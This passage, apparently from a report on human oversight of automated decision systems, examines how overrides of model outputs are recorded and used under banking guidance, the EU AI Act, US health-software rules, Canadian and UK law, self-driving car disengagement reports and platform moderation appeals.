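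The FDIC also told banks to analyse overrides as part of their continuing checks on each model, evaluating the reasons for them and tracking how the overridden cases turned out. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved the model's results, was often a sign that the model needed revision or redevelopment.

Consistent improvement is a much better sign of a problem with the model than frequent overrides. If loan officers override 30% of a model's recommendations and their decisions turn out no better than the model's would have, the officers may be the problem. If they override only 3% and those loans do much better than the model predicted, they probably know something useful. Even then, rebuilding the model may not help. An officer may have noticed on a visit that a business's warehouse was empty, and a bank can't easily turn that into an input, so it would do better to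 keep sending officers on visits.

The guidance also treated every override as a sign that the model had limitations or was not performing as intended. That is too strong, since forecasters sometimes make small changes just to show they are working. The guidance did not warn that a low override rate can mean reviewers are accepting everything.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The guidance has no passage on overrides, but it describes user feedback as a source of business insight for future development. It also recommends clear roles with "well-defined accountability". The agencies still expect a bank to identify who is responsible for key activities, but the guidance doesn't define a model owner or give one person ultimate accountability for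 performance.

User feedback is a poor substitute for override analysis. People report problems they think are worth mentioning, and reviewers in the benefits office might consider a missing income too ordinary to report. An analyst can count overrides whether or not anyone complains. A bank could still justify override analysis under SR 26-2, which keeps the comparison of model outputs with real outcomes as part of validation, but the bank would have to connect override analysis to that comparison itself.

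The new guidance also covers fewer systems. It leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving, and simple rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule that flags every cash deposit above a fixed amount would probably fall outside it, even if staff dismiss 95% of the flags. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the FDIC had set its own threshold at $1 billion.

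SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. In a footnote, they add that they may still act over violations of law, or over unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank could therefore stop analysing overrides without breaching the guidance, but might still face action if a faulty model went unnoticed and caused serious losses.

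The agencies defend the change as matching effort more closely to risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced it, cites supervisory experience, feedback from banks and advances in modelling. The OCC's news release (2026) also mentions reducing "unnecessary burden". According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), industry feedback and recent OCC comments indicated that people were applying the old guidance more rigidly than the agencies had intended, especially at community banks.

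In ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026), Rob Nichols, the president of the American Bankers Association, welcomed the revised guidance. He said the old guidance had created regulatory uncertainty about AI and made it harder for banks to innovate, and he was pleased that the new text clearly excluded generative and agentic AI. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* adds that the new guidance recognises the risk of not using models at all, whereas the old guidance addressed the risk of using bad ones. It also warns that existing risk management expectations still apply to the excluded systems.

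Critics worry more about who will answer for failures. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that SR 11-7 fitted large language models badly but objects to removing it without a replacement. The article notes that the old guidance gave each model an owner, a validator and performance thresholds. It asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call.

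Tom Fox and Matt Kelly, who host a podcast for compliance staff, argue in Compliance Podcast Network's *Banking Regulators Cut Model Risk Guidance* that compliance and internal audit have lost leverage. This is plausible, because an auditor who wanted a bank to analyse overrides could previously point to a supervisor's expectation, but now has to persuade management that the work is worth the cost. Fox and Kelly also fear that thinner guidance will make enforcement more arbitrary. They exaggerate the cut to the core guidance when they compare 109 old pages with 12 new ones, because the FDIC's version of SR 11-7 was only 18 pages.

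The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that some model-risk staff were relieved to be able to concentrate on the models that matter most, while others were concerned that the guidance does not address generative and agentic AI. CRA argues that a bank now has more discretion but must be able to defend how it uses that discretion. The firm sells help with this, but the advice is sound for overrides. A bank that stops tracking them should be able to explain how else it would notice a repeated error.

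Supervisors have still paid attention to AI since April. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that examiners were asking about human oversight and "kill switches". By October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), they were also asking how banks approve and track the actions of AI agents, and how they would shut the agents down. A separate framework from the OCC (2026) helps examiners evaluate banks' use of what the agency calls "Super Intelligence", with sections on human control, accountability, performance monitoring and internal audit.

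These developments weaken the idea that banks can do as they like with the excluded systems. They don't fully answer Fox and Kelly, because a bank can't tell from an examiner's questions which answers would be good enough. The agencies also plan to ask formally for information on banks' use of AI. It is too early to know whether banks analyse fewer overrides than before.

### A binding duty in Europe and a voluntary framework

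European law is stricter about overrides of the credit ratings that some banks produce themselves to calculate how much capital they must hold. Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires these banks to document when staff may override the rating process and who approves overrides. They must also record each override and the people responsible, and analyse how loans whose ratings were overridden perform, including the results of overrides by particular people.

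Looking at results by officer could reveal someone whose overrides are consistently bad, which an average across all officers would hide. But one officer's overrides are often too few to support a conclusion. Suppose an officer overrides 40 ratings on loans that normally default 2% of the time, and two of the borrowers default. The officer's default rate is 5%, yet there is a 19% chance of at least two defaults by luck. A bank should combine several years of results before judging any officer, and even then it should ask what the officer knew about the borrowers.

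NIST's AI Risk Management Framework applies to all AI, including the generative systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It recommends that organisations document who does what, distinguish the roles of people who oversee AI systems, make executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, and decide in advance who is responsible for switching a system off. The framework is voluntary and lets organisations choose the roles, so a company could nominally follow it by naming an owner who lacks the authority to change anything.

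### Does the power to override make reviewers responsible?

A manager at the benefits office might object that the reviewers are already responsible. Each reviewer saw the recommendation, had the papers and could have changed the payment. Someone who could easily have prevented a harm usually bears some blame for it. The office's total is just the sum of its payments, so the manager could argue that if every reviewer answers for their own files, nobody else needs to answer for the total.

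This argument works quite well for a single claim. If the payslip was on page 4 and the reviewer didn't open it, the reviewer should explain why. The argument works much less well for the total, because no reviewer can see or repair the fault behind it.

If the threat of blame made reviewers careful enough to catch 90% of the missing-income errors instead of 75%, overpayments would fall from 100 to 40 a month. But the model would still make 400 errors a month, and reviewers would have to correct 360 of them. The owner should answer for the pattern because the owner can repair the data, which would bring errors, corrections and overpayments close to zero.

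Blaming the reviewers also protects everyone else. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas in a *moral crumple zone* the human protects the system's reputation by taking the blame. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

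A reviewer who can override a system's outputs can easily end up being blamed for its faults. If a claimant complains about a payment, the office can truthfully say that a person checked it. This may satisfy the claimant but leave the underlying fault, an empty income field, uncorrected.

Clearing the reviewers of blame doesn't settle who should take it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. In the benefits office, one person designed the claim form, another connected the databases, a third approved the model and a fourth decided how many files each reviewer would handle. Each may have done a reasonable job, and none of them decided to overpay anyone.

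Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what the person knew or could have done, and blaming the organisation as a whole, because that excuses every individual. His approach is fairer, but it requires an inquiry that takes place after the harm and may take months.

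Naming an owner in advance helps because it makes one person responsible for looking for patterns that many people contributed to. The owner may not have caused the missing income field, but has to answer for how long it stayed missing. An owner without a budget or the right to restrict the model would take the blame for problems they had little power to fix, so the executive should answer for giving the owner enough power.

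### Would this excuse careless reviewers?

A reviewer answers for the care taken over a file, while the owner answers for the number of faulty files and for how likely reviewers are to catch them. Because these responsibilities are different, making the owner answer for the total takes no responsibility away from reviewers. This addresses the reasonable worry that reviewers may feel their own mistakes don't matter much.

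A fatal crash in 2018 shows that a system's operator and the company responsible for it can both fail at once. An Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman crossing the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

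The driver was careless, and Uber had failings of its own. She shouldn't have looked at her phone, no matter how well or badly Uber supervised her. But if Uber had replaced her with someone more attentive, its system would still have depended on people watching a car that rarely required them to intervene.

To judge reviewers fairly, the benefits office needs a standard that allows for bad luck and difficult files. Suppose an audit identifies the ten missing-income errors that each reviewer received last month. If everyone is equally careful and catches 75% on average, about three of the 40 reviewers will catch five or fewer by chance, and disciplining them would be unfair. But bad luck is a poor explanation for a reviewer catching none of the ten, since the probability of that is about one in a million.

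Even then, the line manager should find out what happened before blaming anyone. The scanned papers may have failed to load on the reviewer's screen. If the papers were available and the log shows four seconds per file, both the reviewer and a manager who failed to notice for months have a lot to explain.

### Incentives that make overrides less honest

People override less when doing so can hurt them personally. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyses this with a mathematical model in which a person who goes against a recommendation and is wrong suffers an extra loss, such as an audit or public criticism.

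Suppose a model advises a loan officer to refuse an applicant. Let *p* be the officer's own estimate of the chance of default, *G* the bank's loss from refusing someone who would have repaid, *L* its loss from lending to someone who defaults, and *B* the blame the officer would receive for approving a defaulter against the model's advice. The officer will approve the loan if:

p ≤ G ÷ (G + L + B)

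If G is 1 and L is 4, an officer who expects no special blame will approve applicants with up to a 20% chance of default, which is also the best limit for the bank. If B is 5, the limit falls to 10%, and the officer will refuse everyone between 10% and 20%, even though the bank would gain by lending to them. The log records these refusals as agreement with the model, and the selective labels problem keeps the bank from noticing the mistakes.

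This is theory, but it fits the evidence that judges follow a recommendation to detain more often just before an election. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding the recommendation when the algorithm is unsure, so that people are free to use what they know. An employer could also reduce B directly by promising not to punish anyone for a well-documented override that turns out badly.

Extra approval has a similar effect. Call workers in Allegheny County overrode many mistaken flags despite needing a supervisor's permission, but the study can't show how many more they would have overridden without that requirement. A second opinion is sensible where a wrong override could injure someone. Where the main aim is quality control, a supervisor could instead check a random 5% of all decisions. In the benefits office, that would mean 500 checks a month instead of 1,000, and staff could no longer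 avoid a check by agreeing with the model.

Using agreement rates as staff targets is worse. In System A, the version of the benefits office with careful reviewers, reviewers agree with 90% of recommendations and 180 payments a month are wrong after review. If a manager sets a target of 95% agreement, reviewers have to give up half of their 1,000 overrides. If they give them up at random, they will correct only 455 of the 1,000 errors and still change 45 correct payments, leaving 590 payments wrong. Even if they choose perfectly, 500 will be wrong. Either way, wrong payments roughly triple while the manager's dashboard shows an improvement.

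Owners can respond to targets in the same way. Suppose the owner earns a bonus for reducing the override rate from 10% to 5%. Repairing the income field removes 300 overrides and brings the rate down to 7%. To remove another 200, the owner could look for a second fault to repair or add a confirmation screen that makes overriding tedious. Overrides removed either way would count equally towards the bonus, and the screen is much less work.

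Reviewers' own interests can also distort which errors they report. The FDIC warned banks that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. If a bank pays loan officers for each loan they make, they will probably challenge the model when it wrongly refuses a customer, but not when it wrongly approves one. An owner who studied only the officers' overrides would conclude that the model was too strict. If the owner then loosened it, defaults would rise. The bank therefore needs people outside the lending business to check a sample of the unchallenged approvals.

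SR 11-7 advised banks to tie validators' pay and performance reviews to the quality of their criticism, which it said should normally be supported by independence from the model's developers. SR 26-2 still calls for enough independence to keep validators objective, but puts less weight on how a bank arranges its departments. This could help a small bank that can't afford a separate team, but it also makes it easier for a large bank to have validators report to someone whose bonus depends on the model.

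The benefits office could instead judge its owner by the share of payments that are wrong after review, as measured by auditors who don't report to the owner. It could also use the time from the first week of 70 identical overrides to a repair that passes the validator's test. The owner can't improve either figure by discouraging reviewers from speaking up, although the office would need to prevent the owner from shortening the second by recording a late start date.

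## How do overrides reach suppliers, regulators and the public?

The benefits office can add its missing income field without outside help, because the fault lies in its own form and databases. A fault in a model bought from a supplier is harder to fix. The office has the overrides that reveal the fault, the supplier can change the model, and neither may know whether other offices are correcting the same error.

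Suppose a supplier sells the model to 20 offices, each handling 10,000 claims a month. Ten install version 3.2, which misreads a rare kind of pension in one claim in 2,500. This error gives each of those offices four wrong recommendations a month, and its reviewers catch three. Each office's override rate rises from 10% to 10.03%, which nobody would notice. But someone with the records of all 20 offices would see 30 similar corrections from the offices using version 3.2 and none from the others. If the version made no difference, the chance of that split would be about one in a billion.

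### What contracts, shared logs and registries can do

A contract can require the office to report such corrections and the supplier to act on them. For the pension fault, the office would send the model version, the type of income, the recommended and corrected payments, and the reason for the correction. In return, the supplier might have to reply within five working days, warn its other customers, and keep version 3.1 available so that offices can revert to it. If the contract binds only the office, the supplier gets free training data and the office may never hear what the supplier did with its reports.

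A shared log helps when each party holds only part of the record. The supplier may have the output and model version, while the final payment is in the office's payment system. An identifier that appears in both sets of data lets an analyst join them. HL7's feedback messages for hospitals include such an identifier.

An independent registry could pool records from the customers of many suppliers. Aviation has a long-running example, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US space agency NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Pilots and other staff report hazards and near misses, and NASA removes identifying details before releasing the reports. People have less reason to keep quiet because NASA can't punish them. Voluntary reports are good for revealing hazards but can't show how common they are, since nobody knows how many cases went unreported. An override registry would have the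 same weakness unless every office reported all its overrides and the number of recommendations it had handled.

Privacy limits what an office can share. A full copy of a claim may include payslips, bank details and a medical history, and the supplier needs almost none of this to find the pension fault. Under EU data protection law, the office needs a legal basis for sharing personal data and may share only what the purpose requires. Repairing a fault and training the next model are different purposes, so permission for one doesn't automatically cover the other. Removing names may not be enough, because a rare pension and a small town could together identify a claimant. But if the office also removes the type of pension, the supplier can't see the pattern. Legislators are still negotiating the European Commission's proposed changes to data protection law, according to White & Case's *EU AI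 Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Suppliers may also cite trade secrets, which is a reasonable objection to giving customers the model itself. Even independent assessors have limited access under the EU's AI Act. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets them examine a trained model only if other means of checking it have failed, and subject to trade secret law. But secrecy is a poor reason for a supplier to refuse to tell one customer that nine others have reported the same error, because nobody needs the model's internal numbers to find the pension fault.

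### A chain of duties in the EU AI Act

Under several articles of the AI Act taken together, information about the pension fault could pass from the office to the supplier and, in serious cases, to a regulator, though the Act has no single rule about collecting and using overrides. These articles apply to *high-risk* systems, including those public authorities use to decide who receives public benefits.

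| Article | Who has the duty | What they have to do | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Supplier | Build a system that can log events automatically | Not mentioned; a useful log would probably include them |
| 14 | Mainly the supplier | Enable people to oversee the system | Mentioned as something people must be able to do |
| 15 | Supplier | Control feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Not mentioned; they may be part of the loop |
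| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep logs and report risks | Not mentioned; they may be evidence of a risk |
| 72 | Supplier | Collect and analyse data on performance | Not mentioned; they may be part of the data |
| 73 | Supplier | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Not mentioned; they may help to explain an incident |

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires logging of events that help identify risks and support monitoring by the supplier after release and by the deployer. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places. Their logs must identify the people who verified a match. The supplier of a benefits model has to work out which events to log.

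A log could therefore contain every recommendation and timestamp without showing that a reviewer changed anything. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that such logs aren't enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI share the work. It proposes also recording when someone exercises oversight or tries to repair a misunderstanding, and who owned the final decision. appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*, a guide for practitioners, also lists "user changes" among the things to log. Both are interpretations that don't bind regulators. But the argument is persuasive for the benefits office, because it's hard to see how anyone could monitor that system properly without knowing the final payments.

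*Human oversight* is the only link that mentions overrides by name. Article 14 requires the supplier to provide a system whose outputs an overseer can disregard, override or reverse. The supplier could meet this requirement with an override button that records nothing. The European Commission's text also allows the supplier to specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, so a careful supplier could ask every office to record its overrides in the same format.

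Article 26 requires the office, as deployer, to monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions and, "where relevant", inform the supplier. That wording leaves a lot of room for judgement. An office that sees three odd pension cases a month might sincerely think they aren't worth reporting, but those are the reports the supplier would need.

Article 26 also requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control is relevant and representative. The missing income field falls under this duty because the office designed the form. Banks instead meet the monitoring duty by following financial-services rules on internal governance.

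Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is long enough to investigate a sudden fault, but not to find out whether a borrower defaults two years after an officer overrode the model. If the office deletes its logs after six months and discovers the missing-income fault in the eighth month, it will struggle to find the first claimants it overpaid.

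Overrides could be most useful at the fifth link in the table, *monitoring by the supplier*. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires suppliers to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. But the article gives suppliers no express right to demand override records from customers, so that right has to come from a contract.

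The Commission must publish guidance on suppliers' monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The original Act called for a binding template, so the July 2026 amendment gives suppliers more freedom. A template with standard fields for overrides would still be useful, because offices can't pool their counts if they define overrides differently.

Suppliers send *incident reports* to the national authority. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex, an unofficial online copy of the Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the supplier normally has to report an incident within 15 days of when it or the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious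 disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must tell the Commission about every serious incident.

One overpayment of 150 euros would hardly count as a serious incident, but a model that repeatedly denied benefits to disabled people might, if it breached their fundamental rights. Successful overrides are harder to capture because they often prevent the harm that would have triggered a report. If reviewers stop 90 out of 100 dangerous errors, the authority will hear of at most ten, and only if those ten do enough damage. A regulator that relies on incident reports may therefore think a system is safe when its reviewers are catching most of its dangerous errors. Aviation uses near-miss reports partly to fill this gap, but the AI Act has no equivalent duty.

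Article 73 also affects how quickly a supplier may retrain a system. While investigating, the supplier must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The simplest precaution seems to be keeping an exact copy of the faulty version and its logs.

Under Article 15, if a high-risk system continues to learn after release, the supplier must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The benefits office would create a similar loop if it retrained System B's model on its reviewers' decisions. Correct overrides would weaken the loop, while mistaken overrides and missed errors would strengthen it. A supplier who retrains a fixed model each quarter and releases it as a new version might argue that the system doesn't "continue to learn", but the supplier's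 monitoring duty applies even if that argument succeeds.

### When the EU duties start

The amendments of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties. According to White & Case, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

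The benefits model falls under the earlier date, but it may have longer to comply. Osborne Clarke's text exempts high-risk systems in service before the rules start, unless their designs later change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the office's model is already running in December 2027, it could operate for another 32 months before these duties apply.

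This may give an owner a reason to delay a redesign. If overrides show in 2028 that the model needs rebuilding, the rebuilt version may have to meet the new duties immediately, while the faulty version doesn't have to meet them until 2030. This provision of the Act doesn't specify whether ordinary retraining counts as a significant change in design.

The dates for monitoring by suppliers and for incident reports need some interpretation. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and until those rules apply it's difficult to say who has these duties, even though Articles 72 and 73 are outside the postponed chapter and might seem to have applied since 2 August 2026. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, takes this view in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reports too.

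Guidance on incident reports is also late. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission only published a draft for consultation that September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Latvijas Banka still lists the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus.

When the duties do apply, the public will learn fairly little about overrides. The EU's database of high-risk systems will list each system's name, purpose and status, a short description of its data and logic, and the countries where it is available. Public authorities that use such a system will add summaries of their assessments of its effects on fundamental rights and data protection. No field covers error rates or overrides. A claimant could find out that the benefits model exists but not that reviewers change one in ten of its recommendations.

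### Permission to change an approved model

A regulator approves a particular version of a model. If every correction required a new approval, overrides could accumulate for months before anyone acted on them, but without any new approvals, a supplier could replace the approved model with one that no regulator had examined.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices deal with this through a *predetermined change control plan*. The maker submits the plan when it applies to sell the device. Guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024 recommends that the plan contain a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol.

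For example, the maker of a tool that finds fractures on X-rays could plan to retrain it every three months on images where radiologists corrected the result. The protocol might require two other radiologists to confirm each correction, and bar the release of any version that misses more fractures than the old one on a fixed test set. If the overrides reveal that the tool fails on images from a new type of scanner, and the plan doesn't cover new scanners, the maker may need a new application. The plan therefore speeds up fixes for the kinds of problems the maker expected, but many of the most useful overrides reveal problems it didn't anticipate. The plan also doesn't require hospitals to send their corrections to the maker.

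The AI Act has a similar concept, the *substantial modification*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, this is a change that the supplier did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A supplier that wants to retrain on overrides therefore has a reason to describe the process before release. If a deployer such as the benefits office retrained a purchased model on its own overrides, and this amounted to a substantial modification, it could take on the supplier's legal duties.

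### Feedback rules for US hospital software

US rules on health software have specified what feedback should contain in more detail than the AI Act. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, sets the criteria for certifying patient-record software. Hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

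ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) describes a function that lets users give electronic feedback on "evidence-based" decision support. The stored data must include at least the intervention, the action taken, the user, any feedback the user gave, the date and the location. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) adds that a limited group of identified users must be able to export the data in a machine-readable format.

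An analyst could use these fields to count overrides by alert, ward and month. The fields don't have to include the patient's data at the time, the version of the rule, what the clinician did instead or how the patient fared, so the analyst would often have to check the patient's chart to find the cause of an override. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encourages clinicians to work out with their supplier which actions the software should record, and that discussion would be a good time to add "modified" to those actions.

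The feedback function applied to evidence-based support, such as alerts and warnings, but not to predictive support, which includes statistical and AI models. For predictive tools, the rules focused on documentation. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), suppliers had to provide details such as the intended patients, known risks, training data and outside testing. These requirements became known as the "model card".

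ONC has removed the model card requirement. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the final rule of 28 October 2026 ends the documentation requirements for both kinds of decision support and the risk-management requirements for predictive tools. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* adds that suppliers will no longer submit plans for testing their products in real use and will report results for fewer functions. Certification may no longer guarantee everything it did in 2025, so a hospital that relies on exported feedback should read the revised criterion before signing its next software contract.

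ONC justifies the change mainly on cost. Its *HTI-5 Final Rule* says the change reduces the burden on developers and supports innovation. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that the health department expects savings of more than $1.5 billion. The American Hospital Association disagreed with this part of the proposal and asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion as it was, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

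Hospitals have a good argument for getting documentation from suppliers, because it can help explain overrides. Suppose doctors keep overriding a model's sepsis warnings for teenagers. If the documentation states that the supplier trained the model only on adults, the hospital can find the likely cause in a few minutes. Without that information, the hospital has to ask the supplier or run its own tests. National Law Review advises developers to check which obligations they still have under customer contracts, FDA rules and anti-discrimination law. A large hospital group can probably negotiate a contract that requires the same documentation, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

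### Canada's question and the UK's test

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about risks and safeguards, before they put an automated decision system into use. In it, they state whether people can override the system's decisions and whether there is a process to log overrides. They must also publish the assessment results.

A "yes" to such questions earns points for reducing risk. If a system earns at least 80% of the available points, the questionnaire reduces its risk score by 15%, which can lead to lighter requirements. This gives departments a reason to build the log, but they earn the points for having a logging process whether or not anyone reads the log. A better follow-up question would be how many system changes the log led to last year.

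UK data protection law focuses more on whether human review is meaningful. As amended in 2025, it treats a significant decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it, and it gives people affected by such decisions additional protections, such as the right to ask for a person to intervene and the right to contest the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, warns in its guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. It also treats analysis of how often, and why, reviewers accept or reject outputs as a key part of monitoring risk.

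An override log can support an organisation's claim that its reviewers do more than click "accept". But the override rate alone can't prove it, and an organisation worried about the law might encourage staff to change a few outputs for show. Notes on how reviewers checked a sample of accepted cases would be better evidence. An outside supplier would learn little about what went wrong from either the UK test or Canada's question.

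### Disengagement reports from self-driving cars

California has the best-known public count of people overriding an AI system. For years, its Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their *disengagements* annually. A disengagement occurs when the car leaves self-driving mode because the technology has failed or because the test driver needs to take over for safety. The total therefore includes both driver takeovers, which are overrides, and failures that the car detects, which are closer to fault reports.

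Newspapers often turned the reports into a league table of miles driven per disengagement. Three of the leading companies reported these figures for December 2018 to November 2019:

| Company | Miles driven | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 |
| Waymo | about 1,454,000 | 110 | about 13,200 |
| Cruise | about 831,000 | 68 | about 12,200 |

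Baidu's six disengagements are too few to show that it had the best technology, even though it had the best figure. A 95% confidence interval for its long-run miles per disengagement runs from about 8,300 to 49,000, which includes the figures for both Waymo and Cruise. Four more disengagements, which could happen in a single afternoon, would have put Baidu last.

More data would solve the problem of chance, but not the differences in where the companies drove. Cruise did much of its testing in the dense streets of San Francisco, while Waymo drove many of its Californian miles in quieter suburbs. A car that needs help once in 12,000 miles among cyclists and double-parked vans may well be better than one that needs help once in 13,000 miles on wide roads. The reports also leave out miles driven in other states.

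Companies also had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. In its report for September 2014 to November 2015, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, counted 341 disengagements. In 69 of them, the test driver took over for safety. Google replayed those 69 events in a simulator and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 if the driver had not intervened. This is a sensible way to estimate what would have happened without an override, and few other fields can do it. But the result depends on the company's own simulator, and a company could use an optimistic one to justify not reporting an awkward takeover.

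The figures also depend on how readily drivers intervene. Suppose two companies test identical cars. One tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and they do so every 5,000 miles. The other tells its drivers to wait, and they take over every 20,000 miles. The second company's cars look four times better in the league table, even though its testing is more dangerous. Publishing the figures may therefore encourage companies to intervene less.

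In 2025, the department proposed moving from disengagement counts to reports on system failures, and collecting data on vehicles that stop and can't continue. These events are easier to define than a driver's decision to take over, and they can also occur in a car with no driver. Companies would still drive on different roads, and someone would still have to decide which failures to count. Crashes per mile on similar roads would be a better way to compare safety, but serious crashes are rare enough that a small company might need years to collect useful figures.

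### Reversed moderation decisions

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large online platforms publish how many complaints they receive about content moderation and how many decisions they reverse as a result. Software makes many of the original decisions to remove or restrict posts, so a reversal often corrects an automated output, although it follows an appeal and is not strictly an override.

The figures can mislead even when a platform counts everything honestly. Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly, and decide every appeal correctly. Appealing takes one click on the first platform and a ten-minute form on the second.

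| | One-click appeal | Ten-minute form |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals that users appeal | 20,000 (40%) | 5,000 (10%) |
| Correct removals that users appeal | 47,500 (5%) | 4,750 (0.5%) |
| All appeals | 67,500 | 9,750 |
| Decisions reversed | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| **Reversed share of appeals** | **30%** | **51%** |

The two platforms have the same error rate, but the first restores 40% of the posts it wrongly removed and the second restores only 10%. A journalist who compares the number of reversals will conclude that the first platform makes four times as many mistakes, while one who compares the share of appeals that succeed will conclude that the second is worse.

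The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. These are closer to what the public needs because, in principle, they include mistakes that nobody appealed. Common templates make the reports easier to compare, but platforms can still fill in the same field using different samples and different definitions of an error.

An outside auditor could settle the comparison by checking a random sample of each platform's removals against that platform's own rules. Among 2,000 removals from each platform, the auditor would find about 100 mistakes. The auditor would also need to sample posts that the software left up, since a platform could reduce its wrong removals to zero by removing nothing.
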